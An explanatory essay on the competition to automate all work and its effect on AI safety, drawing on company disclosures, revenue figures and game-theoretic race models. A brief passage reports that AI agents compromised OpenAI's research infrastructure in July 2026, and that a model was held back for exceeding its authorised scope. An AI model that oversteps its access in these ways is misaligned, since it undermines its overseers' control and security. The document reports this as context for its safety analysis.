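# The race between companies and states to automate all work first, and its effect on safety

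## What is being raced for, and who is in the race

Artificial intelligence (AI) companies, robot makers and governments are competing to be the first to reach full automation, meaning machines that can do all or nearly all paid human work, mental and physical, at lower cost than people. Nobody has reached it yet. The race affects safety because testing and safeguarding a system take time, and a company that wants to be first has a reason to hurry. People disagree about how strong this effect is and whether companies or governments can do anything about it.

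Automating single tasks is an old practice. When spreadsheets took over adding up columns, accountants moved on to the work that spreadsheets couldn't do. The same thing is now happening inside AI companies. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) describes how the company's researchers use AI agents, which are programs that carry out multi-step work on a person's instruction. According to the post, as automation advances, the tasks that are hardest to automate take up more of a researcher's effort and become the bottleneck. As long as such tasks remain, employers have a reason to pay people. Under full automation, machines can do every task more cheaply than people can, so displaced workers have no other work to move to. The definition includes cost because an employer wouldn't replace a worker with a machine that cost ten times the wage.

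OpenAI reported that by mid-August 2026 its research organisation used 3.1 agent-workdays for every workday of human labour. eWeek's *OpenAI's AI Research Intern Is Here* points out that this figure measures how much work OpenAI hands to agents, not how many researchers they could replace, though the two are easy to confuse.

OpenAI has long stated its goal in terms of work. Its 2018 charter defines artificial general intelligence (AGI) as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically valuable work." This is close to full automation but weaker, since "most" is less than "nearly all" and the charter's definition doesn't mention cost. AGI most commonly means an AI system that matches or exceeds people across most mental work, which excludes plumbing and most of what nurses do.

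The term "AGI" is also too loose to be a good measure of progress. When OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026, it said the model likely marked the onset of AGI (Franzen, 2026, *'Welcome to the AGI era'*). Three days later, OpenAI reported that people still set the priorities in its research, and that someone had stepped in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours. Both statements may be true on some reading of "outperform", but a system that needs that much steering has not automated the job.

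AI models do mental work, such as writing, programming and analysis. Physical work needs a body, and the roughly human shape of humanoid robots suits places and tools built for people. *Keep the Future Human*, an essay that argues against building AGI, describes AGI as the technology that can replace thought workers one for one and, with robotics, many physical workers too. AI and robotics depend on each other. Wang Xingxing, founder of the Chinese robot maker Unitree, said in an interview with Campbell (2026) in *The Robots Cometh* that the threshold for large-scale commercial use is a robot that can carry out 80% of spoken requests in a setting that is 80% unfamiliar to it. Meeting that threshold takes the kind of general ability that AI developers are pursuing, as well as better motors. A firm that automated every desk job would still have to pay people to build and wire its data centres.

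### What makes a competition a race

Suppose two families want the same house, and the seller will take the first firm offer. A survey takes a week. A family with no rival would wait for the survey, because it would lose little by waiting. With a rival, it may lose the house by waiting, so it skips the survey, even though the roof is just as likely to be faulty. Two bakeries on one street also compete, but the one that opens second can still sell bread.

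A race is a competition in which part of the reward depends on arriving before the others. The prize is what the winner gets that the others do not, whether profit, market position or power. *Keep the Future Human* puts the revenue at stake in trillions of dollars a year. If a fast follower, a firm that copies the leader soon after at lower cost, can take most of that revenue, being first matters much less. At least one leading developer appears to believe that being first matters a great deal. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, the commentator thezvi concludes from the share prospectus of Anthropic, OpenAI's closest rival, that its core business plan is recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems do the research that produces more capable AI systems, which then do the same. On his reading, Anthropic claims that it will lose to its rivals without this. A company raising money has reasons to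 describe its market that way, so the claim is better evidence of what Anthropic tells investors than of how the market will turn out.

A family that buys a house without a survey bears the risk itself, but when an AI system does damage, part of the harm falls on people who had no say in building it. A developer that considers only its own losses ignores that part. Economists would call this a hazard externality. It gives a developer a reason to spend too little on safety even without a rival, and the race adds to that incentive.

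Safety investment is the money, computing power, staff and time that a developer uses to prevent harm from a system, including time spent waiting or testing. All of these have other uses, as OpenAI's figures from the summer of 2026 show for computing power. On 20 July, OpenAI found that agents had compromised its research infrastructure. From then until 6 August, most of the computing power in its reinforcement learning experiments (training by trial and reward) on Astra-class models went to runs that tested safety and security improvements. On 7 August it placed further security restrictions on Astra. Over the following week, the allocation of chips to Astra-class models fell by another 59.2%, but researchers put most of those chips to other uses. The allocation to other models rose by 17.2%, which offset about 85% of the drop and left the total nearly unchanged.

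Staff are harder to track. Documented contributions to safety and alignment at OpenAI rose by 77% between January and September 2026, according to TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. OpenAI attributed the rise to recruitment and to existing employees moving from other work to safety.

Speed and safety do not always conflict. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports that OpenAI held back GPT-6.1 Astra in September because it fell short at staying within its authorised scope. An assistant that exceeds its instructions is both dangerous and a worse product. OpenAI also argues that an automated AI researcher could do safety research. But the delay gave Anthropic, a competitor, more time, since nearly two months passed before OpenAI released the successor, GPT-6.2 Astra.

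People inside the companies describe the problem in much the same terms. OpenAI's charter already expressed concern about "a competitive race without time for adequate safety precautions". In a January 2026 essay, as Quartz paraphrases it, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, argued that the prize is so attractive that nobody inside the race can be trusted to slow it down. By September, according to Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026), executives and researchers were urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to restrain the whole field.

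Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown* (2026) describes the situation using a term from game theory. In a prisoner's dilemma, each side does better by pressing on, whatever the other does, although both would be better off if both held back. Whether the term fits depends on the payoffs. A developer that thinks its own system might ruin everyone, itself included, may prefer to hold back if it can trust its rival to do the same, in which case the problem is establishing that trust.

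### The runners

A frontier developer is a company that trains the most capable AI models of its time. The table lists the main frontier developers, robot makers and states as of December 2026, and what each says it is aiming for.

The statements differ in weight. Anthropic's comes from its *Form S-1* (2026), the prospectus it filed in October, which binds the company more than a slogan would. OpenAI's comes from *Our principles* (Altman, 2026), a post by its chief executive, and from the company's September account of its research. Google's is the mission statement of its laboratory Google DeepMind, Meta's comes from a letter Mark Zuckerberg published in July 2025, and xAI's dates from the company's launch in 2023. Those of the Chinese developers DeepSeek and Alibaba come from public remarks by their chief executives. Figure described its aim when it presented its third robot in 2025, and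 Campbell reports the aims of Tesla and Unitree. The US government's statement comes from the White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025, and the Chinese government's comes from a State Council plan of 2017.

| Runner | What it builds or backs | What it says it is aiming for |
|---|---|---|
| OpenAI (US) | AI models | General AI in as many hands as possible; an automated AI researcher by March 2028 |
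| Anthropic (US) | AI models | Responsible development of advanced AI for humanity's long-term benefit |
| Google (US) | AI models | AI built responsibly to benefit humanity |
| Meta (US) | AI models | "Personal superintelligence" for everyone |
| xAI (US) | AI models | Understanding the universe |
| DeepSeek, Alibaba (China) | AI models | AGI, and in Alibaba's case superintelligence after it |
| Tesla (US) | Optimus humanoid | Eventually, 10 million robots a year |
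| Figure (US) | Humanoids | A general-purpose robot for homes and workplaces |
| Unitree (China) | Humanoids | Large-scale commercial use; its founder foresees a small robot in every household in ten years |
| United States | Its own developers | Global dominance in AI |
| China | Its own developers | To be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030 |

The table does not list "automate all work" as anyone's goal. *Keep the Future Human* says that companies avoid talking publicly about replacing workers. That may be so, but it is an opponent's inference about motives, and Amodei has discussed the subject at length. In *Policy on the AI Exponential*, he expects AI to substitute for human cognitive abilities more generally than earlier technologies did, but he also calls lasting job displacement undesirable and wants policy to slow it. The documents support the narrower claim that these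 companies want systems so general that full automation would follow if they succeeded and the systems were cheap enough, whether or not anyone intended it.

Several of the aims also go past human level to superintelligence, meaning AI far more capable than people. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reported on 30 November that OpenAI's leaders want AI laboratories to agree on limits to how capable such systems become, with safeguards required before each increase in capability.

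### How far automation has come

AI research is the best-documented case because developers measure it in their own work. In October 2026, OpenAI's agents completed, without human help, an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the share rose from 13% to 35%. OpenAI warned that part of the gain may come from researchers delegating different tasks (Infobae, *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan casi la*, 2026).

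Success rates varied widely by task. Agents succeeded at 79% of assignments to monitor a training run and 25% of assignments to write software for serving models to users. The researchers who worked on the initial training of GPT-6 Astra credited every central idea to people. For GPT-6.2 Astra, released in November, some described working out ideas in conversation with Codex, OpenAI's agent for programming and other computer work, and one said his main idea worked well only after Codex suggested a change. According to thezvi in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol*, OpenAI classes that model as its first public release to reach the "High" level for AI self-improvement on its own risk scale.

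Published figures on AI in office work mostly measure how much it is used. OpenAI's *How agents are transforming work* reports that the average lawyer or recruiter at the company now produces more than 85% of their AI output, measured in tokens (fragments of words), through Codex. This shows a move from chatbots to agents among people whose employer makes the agents, but not what share of a lawyer's work the agents do. Outside the company, Axios' *AI agents are here for real this time* (2026) reported in June that 25.6% of a sample of individual Codex users had delegated at least one piece of work that a model estimated would take a person more than eight hours. The sample included only users who had agreed to share their data, and requests counted whether or not the results were any good.

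Robots are much further behind. Unitree, the largest maker by volume, shipped a little over 5,500 units in 2025. Figure's earlier model helped to assemble 30,000 cars that year, all at one BMW plant. Wang puts his 80% threshold anywhere from two to ten years away. Campbell also cites a Morgan Stanley forecast of up to 13 million humanoids by 2035, compared with the world's more than three billion workers. If the forecast is about right, the automation of physical work will lag well behind that of mental work, unless other kinds of machine make up the difference.

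How fast the rest will go is uncertain. The second *International AI Safety Report* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), written with guidance from more than 100 experts, said in February that progress to 2030 could plausibly stall, continue at its recent rate or accelerate dramatically. It tied dramatic acceleration to AI systems speeding up AI research, which OpenAI is now measuring. It also found that systems were weak at reasoning about physical space and at recovering from basic errors in long pieces of work. Systems may have improved in the ten months since, but the low success rates on longer tasks suggest that they still have trouble recovering from errors.

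### Kinds of evidence

No single kind of evidence can show whether the race makes these systems less safe. Economic and game-theoretic models predict how much each rival will invest in safety, based on assumptions about what rivals want and know. The reasoning can be valid even if the assumptions fit no actual company. Experiments that put people or AI systems in a simplified race can reveal behaviour that a model would rule out, but the human participants risk only a few dollars and an afternoon, far less than companies or states do.

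Records from companies, industries and governments cover decisions with real stakes, but they seldom show why people made them. For example, OpenAI paused some of its training in 2026 with rivals close behind, but it is hard to tell how the rivals affected that decision without a comparable company that had none. Companies also write many of these records themselves and choose what to publish. Surveys and testimony show what people believe about the race, including employees who have seen decisions that no outsider has. These beliefs can be mistaken, but they still matter, because a developer that thinks its rival will not slow down has a reason to keep going even if it is wrong.

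## What the first to automate could gain: economic models and market records

How much a developer loses by slowing down depends on how much it would gain by automating work first. Nobody can observe that gain yet, but what employers now pay workers gives a rough idea of its size, and the AI market since 2023 shows how long companies have kept their leads.

### From the wage bill to one company's profit

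The world economy produces about $100 trillion of goods and services a year, according to Keep the Future Human, and labour costs are a substantial part of that. If labour costs are half, employers could save at most $50 trillion a year by automating every job, and only if the machines cost nothing.

A single AI supplier could collect only part of today's wages as revenue. That part, its capture rate, is the product of three fractions: the share of work that machines take over, the supplier's share of that machine work, and its price as a fraction of the wage.

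Suppose machines take over half of all paid work, for which employers now pay $25 trillion. If the leading supplier has few serious rivals, it might sell 40% of the machine work and charge half the wage, for a capture rate of 10%. If several companies sell much the same thing, the leader might sell 20% of the work and charge a tenth of the wage, for a capture rate of 1%. In both cases, assume that running the machines costs 8% of the wage.

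| | Few rivals | Many rivals |
|---|---|---|
| Capture rate | 10% | 1% |
| Present wages for the work the leader takes over | $10 trillion | $5 trillion |
| Leader's revenue per year | $5 trillion | $500 billion |
| Cost of running the machines | $800 billion | $400 billion |
| Profit before research and training costs | $4.2 trillion | $100 billion |

Revenue falls to a tenth, but profit falls to about a fortieth, because competition pushes the price down towards the running cost. Economists use a formula called Lerner's rule to work out how far above cost a profit-maximising company should set its price:

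(P − MC) / P = 1 / ε

Here P is the price, MC is the cost of supplying one more unit, and ε is the percentage of its sales the company loses when it raises the price by 1%. Lehr and Restrepo (2025), in *Price of Intelligence*, apply the rule to a company with a monopoly over AI that can replace human labour. Its customers can only hire people or do without, so it can raise the price a long way before they leave. Once a rival sells a close substitute, the company loses them if it charges slightly more. The profit margins in the table correspond to an ε of about 1.2 with few rivals and 5 with many.

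A fast follower can therefore eliminate most of what the leader stood to gain without taking the lead. If the follower can do the same work for a tenth of a human worker's wage, the leader cannot charge much more than that, however much it spent to automate the work first.

These figures show how sensitive the potential gain is to competition, but they are not a forecast, because widespread automation would change wages, prices and output all at once. The lower case is plausible, however. Anthropic has disclosed about $895.4 billion in purchase commitments and leases, nearly all for computing power and infrastructure, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1* (2026). To recoup this spending, the company needs annual revenue in the hundreds of billions of dollars, according to Understanding AI's *Anthropic's financials are surprisingly strong* (2026). Anthropic is in effect already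 counting on a capture rate somewhere near 1%.

### AI that does AI research

An early lead would be worth more if it grew by itself, as it might through recursive self-improvement, in which AI does the research that produces better AI. Forethought's *Three Types of Intelligence Explosion* adds two feedback loops that run through computer chips. AI could design better chips, or robots could take over all of chip production, from mining the raw materials to running the factories. Either way, the added computing power would then help train better AI.

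Whether the research loop speeds up depends on how quickly improvements become harder to find. Suppose a company's AI researchers take a year to make their own software twice as efficient. The same chips can then run twice as many researchers. If the next doubling takes less than twice as much work, it arrives in under a year, and if the pattern holds, each later doubling takes less time than the one before. But if every doubling takes three times as much work as the last, the second takes 18 months, and progress keeps slowing after that.

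The loop also needs AI to do nearly all of the research. Anthropic said in its amended prospectus that its AI model, Claude, wrote more than 90% of the contributions to the company's codebase in September 2026, but writing code is only one part of research. At OpenAI, people still came up with the central ideas in GPT-6 Astra's initial training. If people must also choose the experiments, the research will be delayed while they decide.

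Computing power is another bottleneck. Testing a new training method requires training a model with it, so twice as many AI researchers cannot run twice as many experiments on the same chips. Each of the loops also has time lags, which Forethought gives as a reason the change is unlikely to be extremely sudden.

None of this helps the leader in particular if its rivals can run the same loop. Two companies that improve at the same rate stay the same number of months apart, but the gap in their capabilities widens as that rate rises. A company four months ahead has about 1.26 times its rival's capability if capability doubles every year, and 16 times if it doubles every month. The case for a lasting lead therefore depends on the loop becoming very fast before the followers catch up.

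A loop that fast would also be hard to make safe. Anthropic warns investors that using AI to speed up its own research may make its models' capabilities advance faster than its safety work, as *Anthropic IPO filing to put AI investment boom to the test* (2026) reports. Companies must list such risks in a prospectus, so the warning doesn't show that Anthropic thinks this is likely. But the same research that could turn a short lead into a large one would also leave less time for testing.

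### Robots that build robots

The other loop is physical. Today, a company that builds a second factory needs more workers to run it. If robots could do the work, factories could make the robots needed to run new factories.

*AGI Will Set Off an Industrial Explosion* (Binder, 2026) estimates the fastest rate at which an economy could grow if robots did all the work and its output went back into making more machines. Damon Binder, a researcher at the grant-maker Coefficient Giving, based the estimate on the US government's input-output tables for 2017, which record what each of 402 industries buys from the others. In his calculation, output doubled roughly every year. Allowing for the time it takes to build things made the doubling time longer, but still well under two years.

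The estimate assumes that AI can do all the mental work people do, and can therefore control robots, and that the owners of the machines reinvest heavily. People now consume about four-fifths of what the US economy produces. If an automated economy consumed half of its output, that output would double every 20 months. Binder does not assume new technology or especially cheap robots. A $30,000 robot that works around the clock in place of a $30-an-hour worker pays for itself in about six weeks, and a tenfold rise in the cost of robots and chips would barely change the growth rate.

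Binder points out that if output doubles every year, a country two years ahead produces four times as much as its rival. If output doubles every 20 months, it produces about 2.3 times as much. The advantage would be smaller early on, because the country must first build the robots and the machines that make them. In Binder's model of this build-out, electricity generation takes about four years to double the first time, so a two-year lead at that stage would give a country only about 40% more electricity.

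Factories take time to build even when money is plentiful. *How fast could robot production scale up*, by Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks AI progress, finds that a new factory usually takes 10 to 12 months to build in China, or six to nine months at best. In most Western countries it takes two years or more. In the most comparable past surges, such as mobilisation for the Second World War, production growth sped up by a factor of 1.4 to 2.2. Epoch AI says it is unclear whether those precedents are an optimistic or pessimistic guide to robot production.

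Some tasks may also be hard to automate. Binder answers that if people must still do one task in 20, production can grow 20-fold before it runs short of workers, because everyone freed from the other 19 tasks can do that one. This works if the remaining task is something like carrying boxes, but most of the displaced workers would need years of training to repair the machines that print computer chips. Binder also considers shortages of raw materials. Cheap oil would run out, and switching to solar and nuclear power would slow growth to a doubling time closer to two years. But mining is only about 1% of output, so even much more expensive minerals would barely slow growth.

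He expects regulation to slow the build-out without stopping it, because any country that allowed the robots would soon be much richer than those that didn't. The production tables cannot support this prediction, which is about politics. His argument also applies more to countries than to companies. The company that first developed the AI would share in the growth only if it owned the machines or could charge a high price for running them.

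Many economists do not expect this. Binder mentions a Nobel laureate's widely cited estimate that AI will add about 1% to US output over the coming decade, and objects that it in effect freezes AI at its 2023 abilities. That estimate assumes AI roughly as it is now, while the other estimate assumes AI that can do everything. Accepting both would still leave open when, or whether, AI will be able to do everything.

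### The race among firms that buy automation

Firms that buy AI also race each other to automate. *The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) models identical firms that each decide how many of their workers to replace. A firm keeps all the wages it saves, but it bears only a fraction of the sales lost when its former workers stop spending, because that loss is spread across every firm in the market.

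In a simple example, two firms each employ 100 workers at $50,000 a year. A machine can do the same job for $20,000, so replacing a worker saves $30,000. Replaced workers find no other income, so the two firms together lose the $40,000 a year that each worker would have spent on their products. The firms split the market equally, so each loses half of those sales.

If only one firm automates, it saves $3 million and loses $2 million in sales, while its rival loses $2 million and saves nothing. If both automate, each saves $3 million and loses $4 million in sales.

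| Change in a firm's yearly profit | Rival keeps its workers | Rival automates |
|---|---|---|
| Firm keeps its workers | 0 | −$2 million |
| Firm automates | +$1 million | −$1 million |

Each firm earns $1 million more by automating, whatever its rival does. But if both automate, both earn less than if neither had, and 200 people lose their jobs. With two firms, this dilemma arises whenever the sales lost per job are more than the saving but less than twice the saving. Both managers will still automate even if they foresee the result. A promise to hold back wouldn't help unless someone could enforce it, since each firm would gain by breaking it.

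A monopolist would not fall into this trap, because it would bear the whole loss itself. The more firms there are, the smaller the share each one bears. In the fuller version of the model, each further task costs more to automate than the last, so firms usually stop partway. They still go too far, by an amount equal to

ℓ(1 − 1/N) / k

where ℓ is the spending lost per automated job, N is the number of firms, and k measures how steeply the cost of automating further tasks rises. For one illustrative set of values, Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that firms in a very crowded market automate twice as much as would maximise their joint profit.

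The example depends heavily on its numbers. Few people spend 80% of their pay on the products of two firms, so the example suits a whole economy better than a single industry. It also assumes that machines are fairly expensive. If the machine cost $5,000 instead of $20,000, each firm would save $4.5 million by automating and lose $4 million in sales, so both firms would profit even though their workers had lost all their pay. When further tasks cost no more to automate than earlier ones, very cheap machines remove the dilemma between firms and leave a conflict between owners and workers. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that better AI makes matters worse in another way. If AI raises output as well as cutting costs, each firm automates more to take customers from the others, and these gains cancel out.

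The result depends most on what happens to the displaced workers. If they regain their full income, firms no longer automate too much, and if they move to better-paid jobs, firms automate too little. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think either outcome is unlikely, because workers in past waves of displacement suffered large and lasting losses of earnings. The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the market concerned, but firms still automate too much when owners spend some of them there.

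The claim that layoffs across the economy cost firms more in sales than they save in wages is so far only a theory. Its main example is the payments company Block, which cut nearly half of its 10,000 staff in February 2026. Its chief executive said AI had made many of the roles unnecessary. This shows one firm replacing workers, but not an economy-wide loss of sales larger than the savings in wages.

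In the model, all firms decide at the same time, so none can gain by being early. Real firms decide at different times. In the example, a firm that automated first would earn an extra $1 million a year until its rival followed, which gives firms a reason to buy AI sooner and increases what the companies selling it could earn. A tax of $20,000 per automated job, equal to the half of the lost sales that falls on the other firm, would remove that reason by making automation unprofitable. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas find that, of the measures they test, only such a tax fully corrects the problem. A basic income would support displaced workers but would not change the firm's choice.

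### How long leads have lasted

Being first has not brought any company a lasting advantage in AI models. TechCentral.ie's *Anthropic's record IPO faces some big questions* reports that none of the paid models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google has kept the lead for long. In 2026, the lead changed within months. thezvi thought that Anthropic's models had struggled against OpenAI's over the summer, and that Claude Opus 5.5 then put Anthropic clearly ahead again, at least until OpenAI released GPT-6.2 Astra. This is one commentator's judgement, but he offered it to explain a slowdown in Anthropic's sales, which does appear in the company's accounts.

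Epoch AI estimates that open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, trail the best closed models by about four months on average. One open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro from the Chinese company Moonshot, costs half as much as Opus 5.5.

Prices have fallen accordingly. The investment research firm Morningstar found that the price of processing a given amount of text at a given level of performance fell 97%, from $17 at the end of 2024 to 50 cents by late October 2026, halving roughly every four months. The newest models have held their prices better. Anthropic cut the price of Claude Opus by 20% in September, although OpenAI had cut the price of one of its flagship models by 80% in July. A company that stopped improving its models would soon face competitors selling equivalent ones for very little.

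Customers do pay more for the best models, however. Vercel is a platform that lets software developers choose a model for each request. By August 2026, open models processed more than half of the text on it, up from 13% in April, yet Anthropic still received nearly two-thirds of the spending. Customers seem to have sent bulk work to the cheap models and kept paying Anthropic for the rest. Vercel's users can switch models more easily than most, so cheap copies would probably have taken more of the spending if they could already replace the best models.

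### What the leaders earn

Anthropic's prospectus contains the first detailed financial accounts of a frontier AI developer. The yearly figures below come from Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO prospectus* (2026), and the quarterly figures come from Understanding AI and the amended filing.

| Period | Anthropic's revenue |
|---|---|
| 2023 | $41 million |
| 2024 | $386 million |
| 2025 | $4.59 billion |
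| First quarter of 2026 | $4.7 billion |
| Second quarter of 2026 | $11.56 billion |
| Third quarter of 2026 | $16.96 billion |

OpenAI publishes less financial information. *Anthropic raises USD 81.3 bln in Nasdaq IPO* (The Paypers, 2026) reports that, according to a person Reuters did not name, OpenAI told investors in October 2026 that its annualised revenue had reached $50 billion and would rise to $70 billion by the end of the year. OpenAI declined to comment. Anthropic's third-quarter sales multiplied by four come to about $68 billion, so the two companies are of broadly similar size, though a company's own annualised figure is not quite the same measure.

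Anthropic's growth is hard to reconcile with a large first-mover advantage. OpenAI released ChatGPT a few months before Anthropic launched Claude, and became far better known. Anthropic had almost no revenue in 2023 but matched OpenAI's within three years. The two companies' combined revenue is less than 0.25% of the assumed $50 trillion wage bill.

Anthropic told investors that each new version of Claude had increased its sales, and that models less than six months old brought in more than 80% of its revenue in the most recent quarter. Many of those customers had simply switched from an older Claude model, and some would have kept paying for the old one if Anthropic had offered nothing else. The figure therefore shows that customers upgrade quickly, but not how many would leave for a competitor if a company released nothing for six months.

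Some evidence suggests that Anthropic's customers stay. The Indian Express' *What Anthropic's IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026) reports that for every $100 a group of customers spent on Claude a year earlier, the same group now spends about $900, even after counting those who left. In June, before the prospectus appeared, PitchBook (2026), an investment data firm, had put the equivalent figure at $140 to $170 and treated even that as a great strength. More than half of the larger customers now use both Anthropic's own applications and the service through which they build Claude into their software, up from about 30% at the end of 2025, and each extra product makes it harder to leave.

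But the growth may reflect how quickly businesses adopted AI agents more than their loyalty to Anthropic, since a customer can spend nine times as much on Claude and also buy from OpenAI. Muppidi and Hirsch note in *7 figures to figure out Anthropic's business* that five customers provide about a quarter of Anthropic's revenue, and that many customers have no long contract and can leave at any time.

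Little of the revenue has turned into profit. Anthropic made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter of 2026 and an operating loss of $567 million in the third. Its net losses were far larger, mostly because accounting rules record a loss when notes convertible into its shares rise in value. Anthropic spent 55% of its revenue on computing and infrastructure in the first half of the year, down from 201% a year earlier, so much of what customers pay still goes to the companies that supply the computing power. If computing's share of revenue keeps falling, the profits could become very large.

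### Racing for a prize that may not exist

These records suggest that the prize is moderate. Being at the front is worth tens of billions of dollars a year in revenue, and falling well behind would probably cost a company much of that. But at least two companies share the front, none has held it alone for long, and the price of anything less than the best drops quickly. Of the two cases worked out earlier, the market looks much more like the one with many rivals.

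Investors seem to expect something similar. Anthropic's share sale in November valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). That equals 15 years of profit in the case with many rivals and less than five months of profit in the case with few. Nobody confident of the second case would have sold at that price. But the valuation could also reflect a small chance of enormous profits, and we can't tell from a share price which explanation is right.

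The records cannot rule out a winner-take-all prize later, because they all come from years in which people directed the research. If automated research became fast enough, a follower might no longer be able to make up a four-month lead, though nobody has data on that.

A company can therefore have reason to race even if its managers read the market records as above and conclude that the prize probably doesn't exist. Suppose they put the chance of the case with few rivals at only 5%. A 5% chance of $4.2 trillion a year is worth $210 billion a year on average, twice the profit in the case with many rivals.

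Expectations of fast growth add to the pressure on AI companies. In August 2026, Anthropic's shareholders were discussing a valuation of $2 trillion. After its quarterly growth slowed from 145% to 45%, the figure discussed was around $1.5 trillion, though technology shares were also weak that autumn. A company whose expected value has fallen by half a trillion dollars after one slower quarter may be reluctant to delay a model. Anthropic must also pay at least $417 billion for chips and servers whatever its sales, which TechCentral.ie calculates is nearly 13 years of revenue at the early 2026 rate. It signed those contracts expecting growth that it now needs in order to pay for them. Anthropic acknowledges in its prospectus that its safety measures could slow its progress compared with competitors that do not take them.

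Companies and states may be racing for more than money. Keep the Future Human argues that they really want power over who gets to use superintelligence and for what. The essay opposes racing on the grounds that the winner wouldn't get this power, because no human institution could reliably control such a system. A company or government that disagreed would race just as hard.

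## Models of competing firms that choose between speed and safety

A developer that thinks the prize is worth racing for still has to decide how much safety to give up for speed. In most economic and game-theoretic models of that decision, competing firms choose less safety than they would if they decided together. How much less depends on a few assumptions, and under other assumptions competition makes firms too cautious or increases safety.

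### How much safety a lead can buy

*Racing to the Precipice* (Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, 2016) describes a race in which the only way to be safer is to go slower. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) restates and extends this model. Each firm has a capability, which is how fast it could build the AI system without precautions, and chooses a safety level between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety level, and the firm with the highest score wins. The winner's safety level is the chance that its system causes no disaster.

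If the winner avoids disaster, it gets 1 and each loser gets 1 − e, where e is enmity, a measure of how bad a firm thinks it would be for a rival to win. In a disaster, everyone gets 0. At an enmity of 1, losing is as bad as a disaster, and at 0 the firm doesn't mind who wins.

Suppose two firms know each other's capabilities and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety level s, the follower can overtake only by choosing a level below s − Δ. Overtaking is worth almost s − Δ to the follower, and staying behind is worth (1 − e)s. It therefore overtakes if

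s − Δ > (1 − e)s, or s > Δ / e

The leader sets its safety level at its lead divided by enmity (Δ / e), up to a maximum of 1. A safety level above Δ / e would give the follower a reason to pass the leader.

With a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 0.5, the leader chooses a safety level of 0.4, and the chance of disaster is 60%. If the leader chose 0.6, the follower could win with a safety level just under 0.4 and expect a payoff just under 0.4, compared with 0.3 if it stayed behind. With the same lead and an enmity of 1, the leader chooses 0.2, and the chance of disaster rises to 80%.

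Extra firms make the race more dangerous because they shrink the expected gap between the top two. If capabilities are spread evenly between 0 and 0.5 and enmity is 1, the expected gap is one-sixth with two firms and one-twelfth with five, so the chance of disaster rises from 83% to 92%.

Information about capabilities can also raise the risk. If neither of two firms knows even its own capability, solving the model with the same values gives a safety level of 0.25 and a 75% chance of disaster. The chance rises to 83% when both capabilities are public, because two firms that know they are level cut safety to almost nothing. A firm that knows it is far ahead can choose more safety, but with these values that doesn't make up for the safety lost in close races.

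### Sharing the winnings

In 2020, O'Keefe and colleagues proposed a windfall clause, a pledge by developers to give away much of any extremely large profits they make from AI. The proposal was meant to spread the benefits of AI, but Bova and colleagues show that the clause could also make the race safer. If the winner has to spend part of the prize on causes its rivals value, the rivals lose less by coming second and have less reason to cut safety.

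Let τ be the share of the prize that the winner gives away, and let d be how bad firms think the donation is compared with a disaster, on the same scale as enmity. The clause multiplies enmity by

(1 − τ) / (1 − τd)

In the race with a lead of 0.2 and an enmity of 1, the chance of disaster is 80%. If the firms pledge half of the prize to causes, and value that half at 80% of what it would be worth to them if they kept it (d = 0.2), enmity falls to about 0.56, the leader's safety level rises to 0.36, and the chance of disaster falls to 64%. Removing the risk would take a pledge of about 83% of the prize. If the firms saw no value in the causes, the clause would change nothing, so the choice of causes matters as well as the size of the pledge.

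The clause in this model takes effect only if every competitor signs, so that firms can't leave it to others to pledge. Firms gain most from signing when the race is most dangerous, and they rarely want to withdraw after learning each other's capabilities. The model's weak point is its assumption that the winner pays. O'Keefe and colleagues warned that a winner might be powerful enough to obstruct any court that tried to enforce payment.

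### Races that take many rounds

The firms in these models choose their safety level once. *To regulate or not* (Han, Pereira and colleagues, 2019) models a race in which two firms go through many rounds of development, and firms copy whatever behaviour has earned the most. In each round the firms share a modest benefit from their products so far. Whoever completes the last round first also wins a much larger prize. Safe work costs extra. Unsafe work is faster, but it may lead to a setback that wipes out everything the firm has earned. In each round, someone may also discover the unsafe work, and the firm then earns nothing in that round.

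If the finish is near, the final prize outweighs everything else. Suppose unsafe work is 1.5 times as fast as safe work and has a 60% chance of ending in a setback. Let the prize be worth 100 per round when spread over the rounds that safe work would take. If we leave out the smaller amounts, each firm earns the following per round.

| Firm's payoff per round | Rival works safely | Rival works unsafely |
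|---|---|---|
| Firm works safely | 50 | 0 |
| Firm works unsafely | 60 | 30 |

Two safe firms finish together and split the prize. An unsafe firm with a safe rival wins in two-thirds of the time a safe firm needs. This makes the prize worth 150 a round, but the unsafe firm has only a 40% chance of keeping it. The firms therefore face a prisoner's dilemma, and both work unsafely.

The result depends on the chance of a setback. If unsafe work is s times as fast as safe work, two safe firms earn more than two unsafe ones when that chance is above 1 − 1/s, which is 33% in this example. But firms that copy success will settle on safe work without rules only when the chance of a setback is above 1 − 1/(3s), or 78%. Between 33% and 78%, the firms would all do better with safe work but abandon it. Below 33%, setbacks are so rare that both firms gain from unsafe work. Han and colleagues conclude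 that safety rules help only in the middle range and could do harm below it. With more than two firms, the middle range widens until firms no longer become safe without rules at any level of risk.

Their advice against rules when the risk is low calls for caution, because they measure social welfare by what the firms earn. A setback that mostly hurt people outside the race would barely lower that measure.

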